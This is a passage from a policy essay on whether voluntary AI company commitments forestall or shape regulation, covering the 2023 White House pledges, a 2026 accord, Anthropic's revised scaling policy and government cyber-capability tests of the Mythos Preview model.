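In that model, firms forestall a law by reducing harm. Egorov and Harstad show that the mere possibility of voluntary action can also delay a law. In the simplest version of their model, a firm prefers to do nothing, and a regulator wants it to change. Both prefer self-regulation to public regulation, which brings inspections, paperwork and other costs. The regulator therefore steps in only if the firm seems unlikely to act on its own, while the firm acts only if it expects the regulator to step in. If either side were predictable, the other would take advantage of it, so both end up acting at random times. The firm acts just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for the regulator.

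In a hypothetical example, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and the change is worth 10 a year to the regulator, minus 2 a year in oversight costs if she has to impose it. The change costs the firm 4 a year if it regulates itself and 6 if she regulates it. The firm then acts at a rate of once in five years and the regulator at a rate of once in ten. The average wait is a little over three years, and the firm acts first two times out of three. If the regulator's oversight costs rise from 2 to 5, the firm acts at a rate of only once in twenty years. The average wait doubles to almost seven years, and two times out of three it ends in public regulation. When oversight is expensive, the regulator will wait even for a small chance of self-regulation, so the firm can take longer to act.

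The regulator gains nothing by waiting, because the delay is just long enough to cancel what she saves when the firm acts first. If self-regulation were impossible, she would have regulated immediately. An AI company could benefit from a similar delay, even before it has restricted anything, if officials think the industry might still solve the problem itself. Oversight costs matter in AI because a regulator needs staff who can judge whether a company's tests are any good.

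In the published version, Egorov and Harstad conclude that activism and self-regulation help activists and harm firms when no regulator is active, but help firms and harm activists when one is. The same pledge could therefore help safety advocates in a country whose legislature would never have acted and hurt them in a state that was about to pass a bill.

Other economists reach similar conclusions. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) finds that whether self-regulation improves social welfare depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers agreements in which the government offers firms publicity and some technical help for meeting environmental goals. Lyon suggests that these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when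 political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. Earlier papers had treated them as a low-cost way to avoid a heavy-handed law.

A pledge can replace a law that would otherwise have passed, serve as an interim measure until a law passes, or cover conduct that no law would have covered. It is hard to tell which has happened, because that depends on what the legislature would have done without the pledge.

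### How people respond to voluntary programmes

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on whether voluntary programmes can forestall stricter rules. They tested voters, activists and government officials, the people who would have to ask for the law, and found that modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

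The results for activists and officials are the most worrying for advocates of regulation, because activists would run a campaign and presumably know when a programme is modest. It would be less surprising for a company announcement to satisfy voters who had barely thought about plastic packaging.

The condition that nearly every company must take part comes from the 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues. In the version published in the *American Political Science Review*, they report more cautiously that they saw the effects "most strongly" when all companies joined, which leaves room for some effect from a partial pledge.

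The invented industry shows why a few holdouts could matter. Suppose the firms responsible for nine-tenths of the harm each cut their share by 31 percent, and the rest do nothing. The total removed falls from 31 to 27.9, so the law would remove another 52.1, and the campaign is again worth its cost of 50. The other firms could make up the difference, but they might not want to make extra cuts on behalf of a competitor that does nothing. People may also dislike letting the holdouts get away with doing nothing.

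Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite, that news of companies adopting a practice can increase support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. They ran two studies of corporate practices that people disagree about politically, a type they illustrate with sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The studies tested two competing predictions. The news might lower support for a law by making the problem seem under control, or raise it by drawing attention to a problem that needs regulation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could mention corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

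The two sets of results can probably both be right, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already chosen to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. Someone who reads that large egg producers have gone cage-free might become more willing to require it of every producer, but less interested in a law that closes battery farms and strictly limits flock size. In that case, voluntary restraint would make a law more likely to pass but also less strict.

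This would fit the American record on AI, where states enacted requirements to publish a safety framework while stricter proposals failed. But public opinion can't explain much of that record, since legislatures passed bans on dangerous releases and governors then removed them, and large AI companies had opposed SB 1047.

The difference could also depend partly on how much of the industry adopts a practice. When a single company does, people learn that the practice is possible and that competitors haven't adopted it, but they may conclude that the matter is settled once the whole industry has. Political orientation also played a role in Dana and Nadler's results, so an average over all voters could hide shifts in opposite directions.

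Neither team asked about AI, where the results might well differ. People already knew that plastic waste was a problem before companies acted, but many voters have never thought about whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. They may first hear of the danger when a company announces that it has blocked such requests, which would make the Dana and Nadler result more likely. But it's easier to see whether a supermarket still wraps its cucumbers in plastic than whether an AI company has secured its model weights, so an empty AI pledge may reassure people for longer.

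In a useful experiment on AI, researchers would vary how many companies make a pledge and how demanding it is. They would then ask each participant about two laws, one that copies the pledge and one that goes well beyond it. If a pledge raised support for the first law and lowered support for the second, that would be strong evidence that voluntary restraint affects how strict regulation is more than whether it passes.

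### The White House commitments of 2023

The pledges that AI companies made to the Biden White House are a good test because much of the industry signed them and researchers later checked what the companies had done. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

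The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to research AI's risks to society and its uses for problems such as climate change and cancer.

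The scope was narrower than this list suggests. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could keep releasing models just below that level without any obligations under it. The September version covered more releases because it applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

In the text of the commitments, companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order came later that year and, by the White House's account, built on them. Trump then rescinded the order, which a president can do alone, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the commitments. No federal statute has since taken the order's place.

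The case that the pledges replaced a law is weak. No federal bill on frontier AI was close to passing in July 2023, so the companies had little to forestall in the short run. The pledges might have kept a campaign for legislation from starting, which would be hard to detect. But on the available evidence, they mostly filled a gap in the law, which is broadly consistent with Lyon's model of weak agreements.

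The gap argument was weaker by 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still describes AI developers' voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. That is a fair description at the US federal level, but it understates the state laws and European rules, which now impose legal duties on some of the same companies.

It also matters how much the companies gave up in 2023. If a law was unlikely, Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts that firms would offer nothing, yet 16 companies signed. They may have overestimated the threat of regulation or wanted good relations with the White House. They may also have promised mostly what they were already doing, and the compliance study somewhat supports this.

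### What the companies did about their promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, which gave 480 decisions. They counted only what a company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest.

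The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged about 45 percent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

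Scores were high where compliance was easy or good for business. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway. The commitment on identifying AI-generated material scored 92 percent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent.

Scores were low where compliance would cost money or expose a company to outside scrutiny. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and nobody got full marks.) They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let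 the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, and they have a decent reason to keep some security measures secret. But at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators publicly, so most of the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

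The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Some promises, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams, were so vague that almost anything might count as keeping them. And the scores can't show whether a company would have done the same thing without the promise.

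Whether voluntary restraint forestalls regulation may depend more on the 16 signatures than on the 53 percent average. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people respond to how many companies join a programme. Voters can learn that number from a headline, but estimating how far the companies had followed through took a team of researchers and hundreds of documents.

### The complaint about false reassurance

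In a 2023 critique, Simeon Campos argued that Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs), a type of company safety framework, were risk management done wrong. In his view, proper risk management requires a company to first state how much risk is acceptable and then show that it stays below that level. He thought RSPs skipped this step but still looked like a serious safety regime, so policymakers might accept a weak one and believe they had dealt with the problem.

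Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary measures in general on related grounds, arguing that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

The complaint undermines the most comforting result in the economic model. In the invented example, the public was slightly better off with 31 units of voluntary removal than it would have been after campaigning for the law. But if people believe the firms have removed 31 units when they have removed only 10, nobody campaigns and 90 units of harm remain. The public gains 10 units, when it could have gained 30 even after paying for the campaign. People can choose sensibly between a pledge and a law only if they know roughly how much harm the pledge removes.

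One reply is Christiano's point that a definite policy gives critics something to attack. Such a policy is also a poor way to reassure people, because in it the company publicly says that its future products might help someone build a biological weapon.

Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny can turn promises into political pressure. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's research on an index that scores telecommunications and technology companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen found through interviews and internal documents that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. The White House scores could serve the same purpose, and they exist only because the companies made promises. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state exactly what counts as success, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public check the results.

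I find neither side's case complete, so the useful question is who has to be fooled.

The specialists who read these policies closely were never reassured, and several published detailed objections within weeks. Busy legislators and voters are easier to reassure, and Christiano's reply helps with them only if they hear those objections.

The same complaint can apply to a law, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. A law that requires a company to publish a framework but lets it choose how much risk to accept may reassure people more than a voluntary framework, because the state appears to endorse the company's choice.

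### The accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments. However, the signatories have since set themselves deadlines, the first of which is to hire an external auditor by the end of December.

In principle, this improves on the earlier pledges in ways that Wang and colleagues recommended. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, but it is much harder to tell whether it has "empowered" a team. An auditor can also see security measures that a company has good reason not to publish. But the public will learn little if the auditor reports only to the company's board, and a company that ignores a bad report faces no legal penalty. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders that month wanted binding federal standards.

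The accord has more potential to replace a law than the 2023 commitments did, because Congress had bills to consider when the companies signed it. The accord overlaps with the yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act but has no equivalent to that bill's suspension power. A legislator who wants a weaker bill can now argue that the companies already have auditors and that Congress should wait for the results. Egorov and Harstad describe this kind of waiting, and here it could last well into 2027.

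So far, the accord doesn't seem to have discouraged the people writing the bills. Trahan outlined her new version of the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the signing, and Lieu is drafting his own bill. But committed sponsors are the least likely to be deterred by a voluntary pledge. The accord is more likely to sway members who might supply the final votes, especially Republicans who would have to override a veto by their own president, because it gives them a respectable reason to vote no.

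The accord's coverage may limit this effect. Six companies signed it, compared with 16 for the White House commitments and 16 at Seoul. Six might be enough to reassure people who think of the AI industry as a few large American companies. People who worry about smaller or foreign developers can point out that the accord doesn't bind those developers, and the experiments suggest that such gaps make voluntary restraint less likely to forestall regulation.

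The accord could also ease the move to compulsory audits. Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028, about a year after the signatories' auditors should have started work. If the companies get through a real audit without delaying their products much, they will find it harder to call a compulsory one unworkable. The voluntary audits would then be the testbed that Karnofsky hoped for, provided that the auditors ask difficult questions and legislators can see how the companies answered.

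It is also possible that Congress would have passed nothing in this period with or without the accord, since the White House opposed even a modest state bill in Utah. If so, the audits are a small gain, and supporters of regulation have lost very little because of the accord.

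## What happens when companies weaken their commitments

Companies can stop voluntary audits and other voluntary precautions whenever they like. The best-known reversal came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published a third version of its RSP that no longer implied it would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. By then the RSP had served as a model for rules in California, New York and Europe. People who want AI regulated disagree about whether the retreat helped or hurt their cause.

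### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund take this to mean that the company would have paused if it thought the risk was too high. Anthropic removed that language. It also listed what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved several of its hardest commitments to the second list.

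| Subject | Before | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections fall behind a model's abilities | Anthropic implied it would pause | No implied pause |
| Starting point for future protections | High, but Anthropic could lower them if rivals had nothing equivalent | Lower, but Anthropic will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Securing model weights against state-level attackers | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
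| Existing ASL-3 protections | In place | In place, and Anthropic commits to keep them whatever rivals do |
| Public account of risk | Mostly reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

The Risk Reports are a meaningful addition because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them why it decided to go ahead. If part of its reason is that a model adds little to the danger from competitors, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. But outside review is compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted much of the report; otherwise, the company judges its own progress.

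Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about losing the fixed thresholds. He told TIME that danger might now increase gradually without any single moment that sets off alarms. That could matter politically, because officials find it easier to respond to an announcement that a model has crossed a threshold than to a series of reports that each show slightly higher risk.

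### Anthropic's account of its own hopes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists which of the company's original hopes for the policy came true. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and that the ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025, were practical to implement. It also counts it as a success that other companies, and then governments, adopted similar policies. It was mainly disappointed that the capability thresholds didn't create a consensus about risk, partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, and that governments acted slowly. It says that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that winning effective government action is "proving to be a long-term project".

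The laws support part of this account, but Anthropic has an interest in people believing all of it. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise benefits if people think politics had made the promise pointless. Keeping this one could have been very expensive, since investors later valued Anthropic at $965 billion and a long pause would have put much of that at risk.

Anthropic also describes the political climate as something that happened to it, although few companies are better placed to change it. I.M.J. McInnis, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that frontier developers have a responsibility to create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this complaint. If no company can sustain caution alone, then by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder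 for regulation than it has.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a different reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had known for some time that strict regulation was unlikely, and says he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the policy's design. He acknowledges that his explanation differs from the company's and says he believes both are honest. The flaw that matters most for regulation is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find danger. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced the company to stop work for years. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he felt pressure to conclude that models were safe enough. A law that required a pause at a threshold would create the same pressure if it let the developer decide when its model had crossed it.

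### Two messages for regulators

Karnofsky thought the change might lead regulators to decide that the companies' statements about safety are empty talk, and that policy shouldn't be based on precautions the companies don't plan to take. Or regulators might decide that companies can't keep risks low without help from the law, and that the current transparency requirements aren't enough. He considered both messages mostly true, and would rather send them than keep living with the drawbacks of the old policy.

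If the cheap-talk message prevails, legislators would probably stop borrowing from company policies, and opponents of strict bills would probably cite Anthropic's retreat as proof that the requirements are unworkable. If the other message prevails, sponsors would probably cite the retreat as a reason to act, and their bills would start to require the commitments Anthropic gave up, especially the commitment to pause when protections fall behind.

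When a company drops a safety commitment, the lesson for regulation depends on why it did so. Suppose a precaution costs a company $2 billion a year if its rivals skip it, because customers leave for faster competitors, but only $200 million if every company has to take it. If the company drops the precaution, a legislator might see that as an argument against requiring it by law, thinking the law would cost each company $2 billion a year. The law would cost each company only $200 million, and the company's decision would be a good argument for it, because most of the original cost came from losing customers to rivals that skipped the precaution.

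Companies might be unable to take some precautions on their own, even if the law required all of them to. RAND thinks that stopping the most capable state attackers will probably require help from the national security community.

Company leaders mostly said that they need law. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators. Anthropic's later proposal to Congress fits this message less well. Its new RSP recommends requiring every developer, at certain thresholds, to provide a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Under the company's draft bill, the government would instead have to persuade a judge that a model was dangerous before blocking it.

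### Whether the old promise was binding

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, several critics accepted that Anthropic couldn't have kept the old policy but were angrier about how its employees had described it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. At events, some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had thought for years that this level of security was unachievable, and says most of them dismissed his concerns.

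Habryka's main evidence is an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company would actually pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

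Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and who had relied on it. He joined Anthropic after it wrote the first RSP, and even Habryka says that Karnofsky had been consistent. But another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, conceded much of the criticism. He wrote that the first RSP and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Outsiders had the same impression. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West describes the old policy as a promise to stop building tools that the company couldn't control.

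So the critics are probably right that Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. It is much less clear that this affected legislation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, claims that it did, telling Thomas that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to argue for voluntary if-then rules when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the point had been to get such rules into law, by showing that they worked and bringing them closer to an industry standard. He blamed their failure on changing politics, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years in advance. He also saw a benefit in learning this from a voluntary policy, because a bad law would have been harder to undo and might have caused a backlash.

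Karnofsky agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh that the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak when RSPs appeared in 2023. But this doesn't show that RSPs caused regulators to miss that opportunity. Showing that would take an example of an official who was considering a stricter rule and settled for company promises, and the exchange with Thomas includes none. The existing company frameworks also didn't stop California's legislators from passing SB 1047.

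### What the effort might have achieved elsewhere

The RSP project also took up the time of people who might have campaigned for stricter laws. Habryka says that in about 2023 the AI safety movement could either tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask them to slow it down, or ask companies and governments to agree on what they would do if AI became dangerous. He guesses that about 60 percent of the movement's talent and funding went to the second plan. Organisations such as METR and Apollo developed tests for whether AI had become dangerous, while people inside companies and governments worked on how to respond if it had. He would have preferred a campaign that explained the risk of extinction directly to policymakers and sought measures with immediate effects, such as legal liability for harm, moratoriums on data centres and taxes on AI chips.

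The 60 percent is only a guess, and nobody in the discussion had a proper count. Habryka made a related estimate, that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP, but lowered it to 15 or 20 percent after Karnofsky objected. Someone who hires for METR also objected that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter listed more than a dozen with earlier ties to the field, most of whom the METR commenter excluded under a narrower definition.

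Karnofsky's stronger reply is that the alternative wouldn't have worked either. Political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of his hopes, which he thought was bad for RSPs but even worse for people who wanted an immediate pause. Testing models for dangerous abilities and adding protections to match, he argued, had at least changed how companies behaved and contributed to some laws. Habryka answered that he had wanted governments to slow development in stages rather than pause it suddenly in 2023.

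Events since then partly support both Karnofsky and Habryka. The laws that passed mostly require safety frameworks, which fits Karnofsky's view of what was achievable. But Habryka points to SB 1047 as the closest thing to a success, because it would have made developers liable for harm without depending on any test of a model's abilities. The bill reached the governor's desk. In the ballot measures of November 2026, many voters also supported direct limits on data centres, though often because of concerns other than catastrophe.

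Habryka also seems to have been right about which thresholds legislators would use. He thought computing power was the only kind with much chance of becoming a basis for policy. The duties in the FRONTIER Act depend on computing power and money, and its suspension power depends on the judgement of the Secretary of Commerce. The central idea of the original RSP was that test results would automatically trigger a pause, but no test result would do so under the Act.

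Karnofsky and Habryka agree more than they seem to. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic had paused alone in the climate of early 2026, it would have looked deluded, and rivals close behind would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more credible from a company in the lead. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he agrees that the RSP shouldn't be its reason for doing so. He wrote that it would look to outsiders as if the company had sabotaged itself with a silly promise and then tried to hold everyone else back. Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted action. They don't expect a Risk Report announcing the same danger to get the same reaction.

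### What lawmakers did

Few legislators, if any, seem to have publicly cited the new RSP as a reason to support or oppose a bill. Some bills that followed it, including the Illinois audit law and the FRONTIER Act, were stricter than the earlier laws. This is roughly what one would expect if legislators had concluded that companies can't keep risks low on their own.

But Lori Trahan, the Act's Democratic sponsor, credited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model instead. Anthropic had removed all references to cyber operations from its RSP in February.

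The White House still seems to trust company promises, since both its June scheme for early access to models and its September accord rely on them. Officials who thought such promises were worthless probably wouldn't have asked for more, unless they preferred promises that weren't legally binding.

The evidence therefore can't show whether Anthropic's retreat advanced or undermined regulation. Too much else happened in the following months, including the release of Mythos, the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If a sponsor rewrote a bill soon after 24 February and cited the RSP as the reason, that would be much better evidence than the order of events.

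The episode shows a weakness in the laws that copied the RSP. SB 53, which Anthropic had urged California to pass, had been in force for less than two months when the company dropped its implied promise to pause. The law didn't prevent the change, because it lets each company decide what to promise. A legislature that wants to preserve a particular precaution has to write it into the law or give someone outside the company the power to require it.

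Anthropic's retreat could also weaken future rules even if no legislator reads the new policy. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to the RSP, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the revision as an excuse to lower their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. That could lower the standard under the FRONTIER Act, which relies partly on the industry's best practices.

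### An earlier and quieter change

Anthropic had loosened the RSP before, apparently with much less controversy. Under the first version, it could relax its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this clause, so that Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

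After that change, Anthropic's promise to pause depended in principle on what its rivals did. Many people still thought it was unconditional, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. Any official who relied on the promise during that period had a weaker commitment than it seemed.

An escape clause is therefore more likely than an open withdrawal to leave people falsely reassured, at least until the company uses it. But the old clause required Anthropic to lobby for regulation if it lowered its standards. Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must describe in its Risk Report what it has done to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund still prefer the open withdrawal. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and planned to rely on the clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk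 even when they added a lot.

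## How a restriction can act as evidence of danger

Williams and Freund expected a pause to alarm officials more than a report describing the same danger, probably because a pause is what economists call a costly signal. A company has little reason to give up revenue by pausing if it doesn't believe its own warning.

The biggest test of the idea so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but withheld it from the public because it was very good at hacking. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models before release. Some of the steps between the two events are well documented, but the evidence for others is little more than their timing.

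### When a restriction is convincing

Suppose an official cannot test new models but thinks that one in five is dangerous. She also thinks that companies restrict 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, they would restrict 18 dangerous ones and 8 safe ones, so a restricted model has a 69 percent chance of being dangerous. But if companies enjoy the publicity and restrict half of their safe models instead of 10 percent, the chance is only 31 percent.

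An outside test can make up for much of that loss. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones.

| Share of safe models that companies restrict | Chance that a restricted model is dangerous | Chance if an outside test also flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 91% |
| 50% | 31% | 67% |
| 90% | 20% | 53% |

Publicity is only one reason to restrict a safe model. A company without enough chips to serve every customer has to turn some away, and it may prefer to say it is doing so for safety. A company that needs two more months to finish a product can announce a two-month safety delay without releasing the product any later.

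Even a very expensive restriction shows only that the company believes its warning. The company may be wrong, which is another reason outside tests matter. An official who accepts the warning must still decide whether a law would help. The company has restricted its own model for now, so the main reason for a law is that the next developer may build something similar and sell it to anyone.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early and unconvincing example. GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it. In February, OpenAI published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of hype. OpenAI wasn't selling its models at the time, so it lost little revenue by withholding one, and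 the decision brought a small laboratory a great deal of attention. No government had a body that could test the claim. Companies later sold far more capable models to the public, which made the warning look overblown, although caution was reasonable with a model that few people had studied.

### The biological safeguards of May 2025

A sincere restriction can also fail to persuade people. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, when its tests could not show whether the risk of the model helping someone build a biological weapon was low or high. Anthropic later wrote that this uncertainty gave it a "weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act.

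The company supported a large trial in a working biology laboratory to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers release more powerful models before the results are ready, so officials who wait for good evidence will always be relying on studies of older models.

A company needs less evidence to justify restricting its own model than to persuade a legislature to regulate the industry. Suppose a company thinks it should add safeguards once there is a 5 percent chance that its model could seriously help a terrorist, while a legislature won't burden a whole industry until the chance reaches 50 percent. If the chance is between those two figures, the company is right to restrict its model, but the legislature will think the company hasn't proved its case. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects AI companies to spend a long time in it.

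The safeguards were also weak evidence of danger because Anthropic gave up little to adopt them. It says it could implement them at a reasonable cost, and it kept selling the models they covered. A pause would have cost much more, but Karnofsky thought that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. People might then be slower to believe the next warning, even if the evidence for it was much better. He didn't rule out a future pause as a warning, but thought the decision should depend on the evidence and the political situation at the time.

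His argument is strongest when a danger is hard to demonstrate. Six weeks after he published it, Anthropic restricted a model over a danger that was much easier to demonstrate.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had an equally good tool.

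Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers of both programs had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of digital fingerprint. When it later reveals a flaw, anyone can check the description against the hash, so the company can't invent its discoveries afterwards.

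Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the restriction cost. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Providing the free use probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because that figure is based on its own prices. The free use also served as a trial for some of the world's richest potential customers. After it ended, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

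*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, a detailed account of a model's abilities and risks, for a model it wasn't selling. The card for Mythos was 244 pages long. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, so the officials didn't have to infer the danger from the restriction alone.

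In the announcement, Anthropic also wrote that such abilities were one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. An official who accepted everything the company said about the danger could therefore conclude that American developers should move faster.

### What outside testers found

Governments wanted independent verification because people disagreed about how much Mythos had changed, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had run hacking tests on AI models since 2023, received early access and did not try to judge Anthropic's motives.

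*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The harder kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and the Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

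These results confirm that Mythos was a real advance, though a smaller one than the announcement might suggest. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, could already get halfway through the same attack. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos did about as well as its rivals on isolated tasks, and that its advantage was in long sequences of actions. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems. The Institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

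The evidence became stronger in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also improving quickly. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

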